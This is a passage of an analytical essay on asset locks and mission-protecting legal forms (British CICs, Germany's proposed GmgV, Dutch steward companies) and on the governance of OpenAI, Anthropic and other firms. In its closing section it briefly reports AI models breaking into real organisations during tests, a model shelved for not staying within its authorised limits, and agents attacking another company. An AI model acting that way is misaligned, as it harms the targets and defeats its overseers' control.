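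That decision would fall to the CIC Regulator, a public official with stronger powers than almost any enforcer described so far. The regulator can investigate a company, sue in its name, appoint or remove its directors, put a manager in charge and ask a court to close it. In practice these powers go unused. *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog* (Preston, 2026) reports more than 37,000 CICs, up from the 32,500 counted in the CIC Regulator's *Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2023-2024*. In 2024–25 the regulator received 36 new complaints and opened no formal investigation, and an earlier annual report called the absence of investigations a "fantastic achievement".

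The regulator of community interest companies (CICs), who also runs Britain's company register, has nine part-time colleagues. The office has an income of £474,000, or about £13 for each CIC, while the Charity Commission has about £223 for each charity it oversees. The government plans to merge the office into the company register.

Other authorities have had to step in. A court fined a youth organisation, Inside Success Union, for collecting money in the street without a licence, and the directors of a CIC for former soldiers recently pleaded guilty to similar offences. The Fundraising Regulator, a separate body, received 73 complaints about CICs in the year to August 2025. These cases concern how CICs raise money and don't show directors taking locked assets. The lack of investigations doesn't show that directors respect the lock either, because hardly anyone has checked. Preston suspects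 that few people complain to the CIC Regulator because few know it exists.

### Germany's proposed company with bound assets

Germany plans a stricter form, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV), or company with bound assets, for which businesses there have campaigned since 2019. They argue that the existing forms are insecure and expensive to adapt. According to taz's *Neue Unternehmensform*, owners can write an asset lock into an ordinary company's articles, but a later shareholders' resolution could remove it. Some owners give a foundation a veto share to prevent that, but smaller firms find this too costly and complicated.

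Sanders and Neitzel (2025), in *Steward Ownership*, describe one version of the plan, a full draft law that they and other academics wrote in 2024 at the request of members of parliament. In February 2026 the justice ministry (BMJV) and the finance ministry (BMF) published another, a six-page outline titled *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026).

The ministries want the lock so that no decision is influenced by its effect on the participants' own profits, which is close to the case for an anti-extraction clause. A GmgV would have members instead of shareholders, and nobody could buy, sell or inherit a membership. The company could never distribute its profits. A departing member would get back no more than she had paid in, and any assets left after a closure would go to another GmgV or to the state. The company could not convert to another German legal form.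 The ministries would let it move to another EU country only if it adopted a form with a comparable lock.

The outline also limits indirect payments. Executives could not receive bonuses linked to results, and interest on loans and fees for advisers could not exceed the usual level. If Ana ran Millbrook as a GmgV, she could draw a normal salary, but she would gain nothing from a good year or from the rival's £20 million. The GmgV would be stricter than any form in use in Britain or the United States, but it leaves gaps that the illustrative clause closes. A member could still own shares in a supplier or take a job with a buyer afterwards, and "usual" pay for the head of an AI company is very high.

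The two versions differ most on outside investors. The academics would let a GmgV sell contracts that pay a limited share of its profits, as long as the investors were neither members nor relatives of members. The ministries would ban all finance linked to profit, including loans whose interest rises with results. Green party members of parliament object in a motion, *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, 2026), that this ban would deprive startups of capital. They argue that separating voting rights from profit rights is enough to protect the lock. An anti-extraction clause likewise doesn't restrict investors who share in profits but have no vote. The motion would also allow performance-related pay for managers, which is much harder to reconcile with the lock's purpose.

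### Objections to a permanent lock

Most German critics object to the asset lock's permanence. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2026), a free-market think tank, calls the GmgV a "romantic nightmare" that would leave the country with tied-up or even dead capital. The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) also warns of misplaced capital in its *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), and adds that the lock would make it harder for the best owner to acquire a business.

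The criticism has some force. Ordinary owners of a printing firm with €50 million in the bank and a shrinking market would probably withdraw the money and invest it in something more promising. If the firm were a GmgV, its members would gain nothing by withdrawing the money and might prefer to spend it on new ventures that preserve their own jobs. Sanders and Neitzel reply that the term "asset lock" is misleading, because the company can sell any of its assets, or its whole business, to a better owner, and only the proceeds stay locked. The members could also dissolve the firm and pass the €50 million to another GmgV. The lock therefore still lets members move the money to a better use, but it removes their main reward for doing so.

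Permanence is also what makes the form valuable. A founder would not give up her claim on a company if her successors could vote to take that claim for themselves. Under the academics' draft, an existing company could convert only with every member's consent, so the first owners would at least choose the lock freely.

Other critics ask who would supervise the managers. Shareholders normally watch managers because they lose money when managers overpay themselves. In a GmgV, members and managers will often be the same people, and they could agree on generous consultancy contracts for one another. Sanders and Neitzel take this seriously. They considered requiring a supervisory board but rejected it as too expensive for small firms and too easy to fill with friends and family. Their draft relies on these steps instead:

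1. The managing director records every transaction with members and their relatives, and writes an annual report on the asset lock.
2. An auditor checks the report, or a tax adviser in a small company, and the company publishes the result.
3. A supervisory association investigates if the report, a whistleblower or anyone else gives it reason to suspect a breach.
4. The association can sue to recover the money on the company's behalf, or ask a court to dissolve the company.

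A member who received a hidden profit would have to repay it and could lose her membership. The ministries prefer audits every year or every two years by the associations that already inspect German cooperatives. They would also require a supervisory board in any GmgV with more than 20 members.

Either system would probably work better than Britain's, since an audit does not depend on somebody complaining. But in the academics' draft, each GmgV chooses its own association and helps to pay for it. That matters little if an association has hundreds of small members, but one that got most of its fees from a single AI developer would hesitate to drive that developer away.

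### Where the German and Dutch plans stand

The German plan was on the agenda of the coalition that collapsed in November 2024. According to Stiftung Marktwirtschaft's *Die „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“* (2026), it then found a new advocate among the conservatives and entered the next coalition's agreement in spring 2025. dpa-AFX's *SPD-Minister schlagen neue Form von Unternehmen vor* reported that the rest of the government had not yet agreed to the two ministries' outline when they presented it. Haufe's *Rahmenkonzept zur Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen (GmgV)* explains that the ministries would consult the German states and professional bodies before drafting a law.

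The notaries' association, Deutscher Notarverein, welcomed the plan in *Rahmenkonzept des BMJV und BMF für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), while the lawyers' association opposed much of it. In their motion of July 2026, the Greens asked the government to produce a bill as soon as possible. On 3 November a critic's press release, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), still referred only to the outline, and no bill appears to have followed.

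The Dutch proposal is less developed. In January 2025 a group of lawyers and researchers sent the justice minister nine pages of principles for a *rentmeestervennootschap*, or steward company. Unlike a GmgV, it would have shareholders, who could receive uncapped dividends but could not vote. A council of stewards would hold the votes. The stewards could not own shares that pay dividends, and a Dutch law on top incomes would limit their fees. A public prosecutor or an interested party, such as an employee, could ask a court to remove a steward who broke the rules.

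Sanders and Neitzel point out that the principles do not stop the managing director from owning shares. She could also fill the council with friends, since a single steward would be enough. The company could convert back into an ordinary one if a court approved and the assets it had built up stayed protected.

| | Delaware PBC | British CIC | German ministries' outline | Dutch principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
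| Dividends to those in control | Allowed | Up to 35% of profits in total | Banned | Banned for stewards, allowed for managers |
| Pay | No special limit | Reasonable | Usual level, no bonuses | Statutory limit for stewards |
| Leaving the form | Majority of voting stock | Only for another locked form | Only for a comparable form abroad | With a court's approval |
| Outside enforcer | None | Regulator | Audit association | Court, at the request of a prosecutor or interested party |

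### Locks made by statute and by contract

A lock in a charter or contract lasts only until the parties who can change it agree to do so. OpenAI's investors pressed for the removal of its profit cap, and Magnum rewrote the bylaws that protected Ben & Jerry's directors. A CIC's owners cannot amend its asset lock, however large their majority, because statute imposes it. The statute also saves them the cost of drafting a lock, and lenders and customers can tell from the company's name which terms apply.

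But legislatures can change the rules too, and for every company at once. Britain used to have a second cap on CIC dividends, which limited the annual payment on each share to 20% of what the holder had paid for it. If Ana paid £10,000 for her shares, she could receive at most £2,000 a year. The government abolished this cap in 2014 to attract investors, and her limit rose to £350,000 without any vote by Millbrook. A trillion-dollar AI developer could lobby for a similar change, though it would have to do so in public and persuade people who do not own its stock.

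Companies can also try to escape an asset lock by converting into a foreign legal form. Germany's justice ministry once argued that EU law required such conversions to be unrestricted. Sanders and Neitzel warned that any later generation could then turn a GmgV into a French stock corporation and sell it for personal profit. The 2026 outline would prevent this, if it is compatible with EU law.

### Whether an AI developer could use a locked form

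A small or steadily profitable AI company could become a CIC today. A developer that needs $100 billion for computing would struggle to raise it as a CIC or under the proposed GmgV, because both forms limit what a company can offer investors in return.

Loans are the simplest option, since either form could pay a fixed rate of interest. Suppose lenders can earn 5% safely elsewhere, and believe that the developer has a 10% chance each year of failing and repaying nothing. To do as well on average, they must charge r, where

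0.9 × (1 + r) = 1.05,

which gives a rate of about 16.7%. On $100 billion the developer would owe $16.7 billion a year, whether or not it earned anything. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so it could pay such a bill only by borrowing or raising still more. The interest would itself make failure more likely, and lenders would ask for a higher rate. Under the German outline, somebody would also have to decide whether 16.7% was a "usual" rate.

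Lenders have less reason than shareholders to want a risky model released early, because they gain nothing when the company's value rises and lose everything if a disaster destroys it. But they want their interest on time, and a long safety delay could threaten those payments. If the developer defaulted, its creditors' claims would take priority over the asset lock in every one of these legal forms, and they could have its models sold to the highest bidder.

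Shares with a fixed return would avoid the risk of default, because a company can skip a dividend in a bad year. In a CIC, those dividends would still count towards the 35% cap. Paying 15% on $100 billion of shares, or $15 billion, would require about $43 billion of distributable profit. A mature company might manage that, but investors in a young one hope mainly for a rise in the share price, and profits that shareholders will never receive cannot raise a CIC's share price much. The German outline rules out shares altogether. The academics' version would allow something similar by contract, and OpenAI's capped profit shares of 2019 were fairly close to what it describes.

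The Dutch principles suit an AI developer best, because they allow non-voting shares with uncapped dividends, which resemble the Class N stock that Anthropic gives its business partners. Investors would lose one common way of cashing out, because they would get back only their original investment if the company closed. The developer would also need to bar its managers from owning those shares, because the principles do not.

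A developer could instead put a locked company on top of an ordinary one. A CIC might hold one share in an AI company that carried all the votes but no claim on its money, while the AI company sold non-voting stock to investors. The people who ran the CIC could sell control only at its full value, and the asset lock would cover the proceeds. The German outline would make this difficult, because it forbids a GmgV from only managing its own assets. In Britain the lock would protect only the CIC's property, much as OpenAI's 2015 charter protected only the nonprofit's. The CIC's directors could still buy stock in the AI company unless that company's own charter stopped them.

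## What the cases show about when a lock holds

The British and German forms have an asset lock that a company's owners cannot remove. Most of the other companies relied on charters, trusts and contracts, with very mixed results. The table compares the cases using the six routes from control to money described earlier. It leaves out DeepMind, whose founders' plan Google never agreed to, and LawZero, which is too new to have faced much pressure.

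| Case | Who controls | Routes closed | Who can amend | Who can enforce | Source of money | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019–2025 | Nonprofit's board | Payouts and share value, for most directors | The board, with Microsoft's approval | Attorneys general | Investors, mainly Microsoft | Staff and Microsoft reversed Altman's dismissal; investors got the profit cap removed |
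| OpenAI since 2025 | Foundation, most of whose directors also sit on the company's board | Sale of control, partly | The Foundation; California must agree to change its memorandum | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Investors | Safety committee twice asked for a delay and met no resistance, by its chair's account |
| Anthropic | Trustees elect most directors; founders hold 50.1% of general votes | Payouts and share value for trustees; almost none for founders | Trustees with stockholders, or a supermajority of stockholders | The company and long-standing stockholders | Investors, including Google and Amazon | No public clash so far |
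| Ai2 | Nonprofit board | Payouts and share value | Only a legislature, for the ban on payouts | Attorney general and tax authority | Donors, government, Nvidia, Google | Main funder reportedly changed its terms; leading researchers left for Microsoft |
| Patagonia | Purpose trust that the family oversees | Payouts, share value, sale | The trust, for the company's charter | Holdfast, as a shareholder | Sales of clothing | No serious test yet |
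| Ben & Jerry's | Owner ran the business; independent board guarded the mission | Payouts and share value, for independent directors | The owner, if courts uphold its new bylaws | Mostly the company itself, which the owner runs | The owner | Owner replaced the independent directors |
| Zeiss | Two state ministers and a council they appoint | Payouts, share value, most sales | Ministers and a supervisory authority, within narrow limits | Employees and Abbe's descendants, against amendments | The companies' profits | Ownership survived; the cap on managers' pay did not |
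| Novo Nordisk | Foundation with 77% of votes | Sale of control | The foundation, with a Danish regulator's consent | The regulator | Profits and outside shareholders | Foundation replaced most of the board, and its decision held |
| Hershey | Trustees who elect one another | Payouts and share value; pay, since 2016 | Trustees and attorney general, for the pay limit | Pennsylvania's attorney general | The company's profits | Attorney general opposed a sale, which collapsed, and twice had to limit fees |
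| xAI, as a benefit corporation | Elon Musk | None | Its board and stockholders | Stockholders | Investors | Dropped the status almost unnoticed |
| British CICs | Directors and members | Payouts above 35% of profits; sale and conversion | Only the legislature | CIC Regulator | Trade; investors with capped dividends | Regulator opened no formal investigation in 2024–25 |

These cases are more useful for seeing where a failure began than for estimating how often locks fail, because several are famous for having gone wrong. Five conditions explain most of what happened, although each has a case that fits it poorly.

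### People who profit must not control amendments

The investors who wanted OpenAI's profit cap removed had approval rights over changes to the structure, and some could take their money back if the cap stayed. Magnum wrote the new bylaws that made Ben & Jerry's directors ineligible. At Zeiss, the ministers who can amend the statute would gain nothing from a sale of the foundation's companies, which it has kept for more than a century.

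But people who don't stand to profit from weakening a lock sometimes weaken it too. The British government removed one of the two caps on CIC dividends without a vote by any CIC's owners. OpenAI's nonprofit dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in its tax return for 2024, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. A tax return does not amend a charter, but the change suggests how easily a board can loosen a purpose that gets in the way of growth. Changing a lock should therefore also require the consent of somebody whose job is to defend it.

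Anthropic has prepared for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission acquires its controlling Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, Reuters reports. Those provisions only require directors to balance the mission against profit, so they are a much weaker safeguard than the trust they would replace.

Fried and Reiter would reject the condition itself. They expect any future company with mission guardians to copy Anthropic and let investors override the guardians. The final decision would then belong to people who would earn more without the lock.

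### Someone outside must be able to sue

An enforcer needs standing, information and money, and a lock can fail if any one of them is missing. Ben & Jerry's directors knew what their owner had done and had lawyers to argue their case, but a judge found that they had no right to enforce most of the agreement. Britain's CIC Regulator has ample standing but a budget of only about £13 a year for each company.

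Hershey is the best example of an enforcer who made a difference, though Pennsylvania's attorney general needed two settlements to limit directors' fees.

Patagonia is harder to classify. Lu (2024) describes its trust as a mechanism for direct stakeholder governance, but employees received no votes and the founder's announcement named no one to enforce the trust's rules. Nothing has gone wrong so far, but the lack of an enforcer would matter only once the people in control wanted to break those rules.

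### The company must not need the next investor's permission

Novo Nordisk pays for its research out of profits, and outsiders buy its shares knowing they will never control it. Anthropic's listing suggests investors will accept similar terms from an AI developer, at least when they expect it to grow quickly.

OpenAI's history shows why that first acceptance can't be relied on. Its investors in 2019 signed a document that put the charter ahead of their returns. Those terms did not last once OpenAI had to raise more money, and two months after the restructuring SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment, according to Business Standard. A company can protect its lock if it can survive a refusal from the next investor. Anthropic has enough cash to do so for some time, but its computing commitments are so large that it will probably need outside money again.

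A company can also have no investors and still depend on somebody's permission, as Ai2 depends on its main funder.

### Management must not control the controllers' pay or seats

Ben & Jerry's directors alleged that Unilever had stopped paying their fees, and Magnum later ended their eligibility to serve. At Zeiss, ministers appoint the council that votes the foundation's shares, and a formula sets the council members' fees. Hershey's managers did not control the trustees' fees either, but the trustees set those fees themselves, and critics thought them too high. So someone other than managers and controllers has to set these fees.

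Anthropic's trustees choose one another, which protects them from managers, but they must consult the directors and the chief executive before filling a seat. Most companies on Nasdaq must have an independent committee nominate directors. Reuters reports that Anthropic is using its exemption as a "controlled company" to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominating committee. She cannot veto the trust's choice of directors, though she will have some say in who else joins the board.

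Keeping a foundation's directors apart from a company's managers can protect the mission, but it can also leave the directors less attached to the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, cites research on foundation-owned companies. Some studies suggest that this separation stops managers from putting profit first, while others find that the companies flourish when the foundation's directors feel like "virtual owners". Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to develop that feeling in one-year terms, according to the chapter, and two of the first five had already left without being replaced when it was published. Novo Nordisk has the opposite problem, because its foundation's chairman is deeply attached to the company and now chairs it as well. A non-renewable six-year term would give trustees time to learn the business and no reason to please anyone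 in order to stay.

### Amoral drift, and staff who hold the missing stake

The remaining condition is that key staff must not hold the financial stake that the controllers gave up. At OpenAI in 2023, key staff did hold such a stake, and the board could not make its removal of Sam Altman last. *AI Governance*, an article by the venture fund Variant, notes that Altman's return required no change to the formal structure.

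The Harvard Law Review chapter explains such episodes with the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of amoral drift. The theory originally described how listed companies shed their social commitments over time. It starts with a shareholder who dislikes the harm her company does only to the extent that she feels responsible for it.

Suppose a company has 1,000 equal shareholders, each of whom would give up 50 cents to prevent a dollar of harm to other people. A bidder plans to drop a safety practice, which would do $300,000 of harm to others, and offers each shareholder $100 more than her shares are worth. If one shareholder could decide the outcome alone, she would refuse, because preventing the harm is worth $150,000 to her and she would gain only $100 by selling. But if the chance that her shares decide the outcome is one in 10,000, refusing is worth just $15 to her, so she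 sells. The others reason the same way, and the bid succeeds even though each of them would have refused it if the decision were hers alone.

Directors who want to keep their company independent can foresee this, so they drop the safety practice themselves before a bidder appears. Many also believe the law requires them to maximise the share price. Hart and Zingales's remedies therefore move power from shareholders to the board or the founder, for example through shares with unequal voting rights.

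OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. When the chapter appeared, neither company had scattered shareholders. Both had irreplaceable engineers and computing suppliers, whom they had paid partly in equity because young companies are short of cash and banks will not lend to them. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". An employee who receives only a salary would rather work for a stable company, since she could lose her job if a gamble failed. A large equity stake makes the gamble more attractive because she would share in the gains. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, she can also halt the company by leaving.

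OpenAI staff sold shares in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. During the crisis between those dates, outside investors had been pulling out of the sale and considering whether to value the equity at zero. A stake worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would be worth about $2.8 million at the later one, or nothing if the equity was worthless. The chapter presents its account of the staff's motives as speculation.

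Later events make the theory look too simple. In late November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new ones, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of a later Axios article. Nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had just become millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, and most of their stock was still locked up, so they had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Telling a reporter that training should stop is much easier than stopping it, but a financial stake clearly does not determine what people want.

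### Clauses that could reach staff and suppliers

An anti-extraction clause that covered every employee would remove the conflict, but it would probably drive many of them away. Ai2 could not pay its researchers in shares, and it lost several of its best to a company that could. A developer that wants to keep its staff needs a milder clause.

One option in the chapter is to link employees' share awards to safety. After three years, employees would receive more shares if the company had met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it had not. A board that had drifted from the company's mission could adjust the measurements, so the chapter suggests having an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, judge the results. Timing is a harder problem, because an award that pays out after three years does not account for a danger that appears after ten, and few engineers would wait ten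 years to be paid.

Another option is "flexible low yield paper", a low-interest loan that converts into shares if the company abandons its mission. Suppose a developer is worth $110 billion in total and owes $10 billion on such loans, which leaves its shares worth $100 billion. If it drops the mission, the lenders receive a fifth of the shares in place of the debt. The existing shareholders then own 80% of $110 billion, or $88 billion, and an engineer's $5 million stake shrinks to $4.4 million. She gains from dropping the mission only if doing so raises the company's value above $125 billion.

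The penalty falls on staff, investors and suppliers, without taking shares away from anyone who complies. The company could use the borrowed cash to pay people who would otherwise demand equity. But it must find lenders who will accept a low return for a good cause, and according to the chapter, private companies are unlikely to find many. A listed company could at least offer such loans to the public. The contract would also have to define what counts as abandoning the mission and name someone to decide whether that has happened.

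Suppliers are easier to bind than staff because there are only a few of them, each with a negotiated contract. A developer could require its cloud provider to keep supplying computing at the agreed price for two years, whoever the board appoints or dismisses. That would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. Altman told an interviewer that the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. A promise by the provider not to hire the developer's staff during a dispute would help even more, but it would risk breaching competition law because it restricts where people can work.

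### AI Now's comparison of three companies

A lock can meet all these conditions and still make no difference to what the company does. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, looked for such a difference by comparing the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. The three claim much the same purpose, but Google is an ordinary corporation and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust. OpenAI has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit hybrid and a public benefit corporation, so Lévesque could also compare structures over time within one company.

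She finds that the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any conflict in favor of their financial interest. She attributes this to the cost of AI, which forces them all to keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

This account of the pressure on these companies is reasonable, but three cases cannot establish that structure has no effect. All three companies need enormous sums, so if they behave alike, the reason may be that structure doesn't matter or that the need for money outweighed its effect. "Any" conflict is also too strong if the chair of OpenAI's safety committee was right to testify that the committee had obtained delays.

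Lévesque expects stock-market listings to weaken the mission further, though they also give campaigners new tools. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which announced the report, mentions shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. If Anthropic misled investors about how its trust works, for instance, they might be able to sue. But investors generally have to show that they lost money, so such a suit is least useful when ignoring the mission raises the share price.

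### Safety ratings

Published ratings seem to offer a more systematic test. Anthropic came first in a twice-yearly safety ranking reported in AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), although the industry as a whole did badly. The trust may not be the reason Anthropic ranked first.

Some ratings, however, count structure as part of safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic 75% on whether it has an oversight body besides its board, and cites the trust as the reason. A company with a trust will score better on that scale even if the trustees never act. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is stricter on a similar point. It gave OpenAI no credit for empowering trust and safety teams, because it did not count forming a Safety and Security Committee as empowering them.

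Bank failures in the global financial crisis are a reason to prefer the stricter approach. Whitehead writes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that most of the failed banks had met the criteria for good governance on paper.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it made that promise conditional, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The trust existed but did not yet elect most of the board. The earlier policy, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes it, provided only for consulting the trustees about changes.

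Later that year Anthropic slowed down anyway. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Ya Libnan reported that by the end of November the company had also pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

The trust's appointees gained their majority in April, after the promise was dropped and before the pauses began, so the trust may have contributed to the change. But between February and November the models also became more capable, several of them broke into real organisations during tests, and Anthropic raised a great deal of money. Any of these could explain the change even if the trust had no effect.

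OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026), and paused training of its most capable models again in September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). By 19 November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

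It is unclear whether the Foundation's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees pushed for any of these decisions. The companies also had commercial reasons to make them. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, and a model that exceeds its authority can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. A board that cared only about long-term profit might well have paused too.

Meta has no mission lock, yet Mark Zuckerberg said in September that it had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If a company under a trust had done this, people would have cited it as proof that trusts work. But Meta is not a pure example of shareholder control. Whitehead names it with Alphabet as a pioneer of shares that let founders outvote everyone else, so Zuckerberg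 could accept a delay even if his investors disliked it. He also has a very large financial stake in the result, unlike the trustees at Millbrook, who had all of the votes but none of the money.

Competition affects companies of every form. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as indicating that the company will not slow down on its own. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all spoke in favor of limits on AI within hours of one another. According to Ya Libnan, Dario Amodei wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure that everyone complied. Even a trustee with no shares might agree with him and vote against a delay, because a less careful rival would take the lead.

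The companies may have differed more over military work. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that the Pentagon tried to intimidate Anthropic, and that Google quietly signed an AI deal with the Pentagon after senior managers had insisted it would not give in. He fought the deal from inside Google, so he gives only one side. If Anthropic held out longer, its founders' convictions could explain that just as well as its trust could. DeepMind's founders had once sought a licence that would have kept their technology out of weapons and surveillance, but Google never agreed to it. With an outside enforcer, such a licence might have ruled out parts of the deal regardless of what Google's managers wanted.
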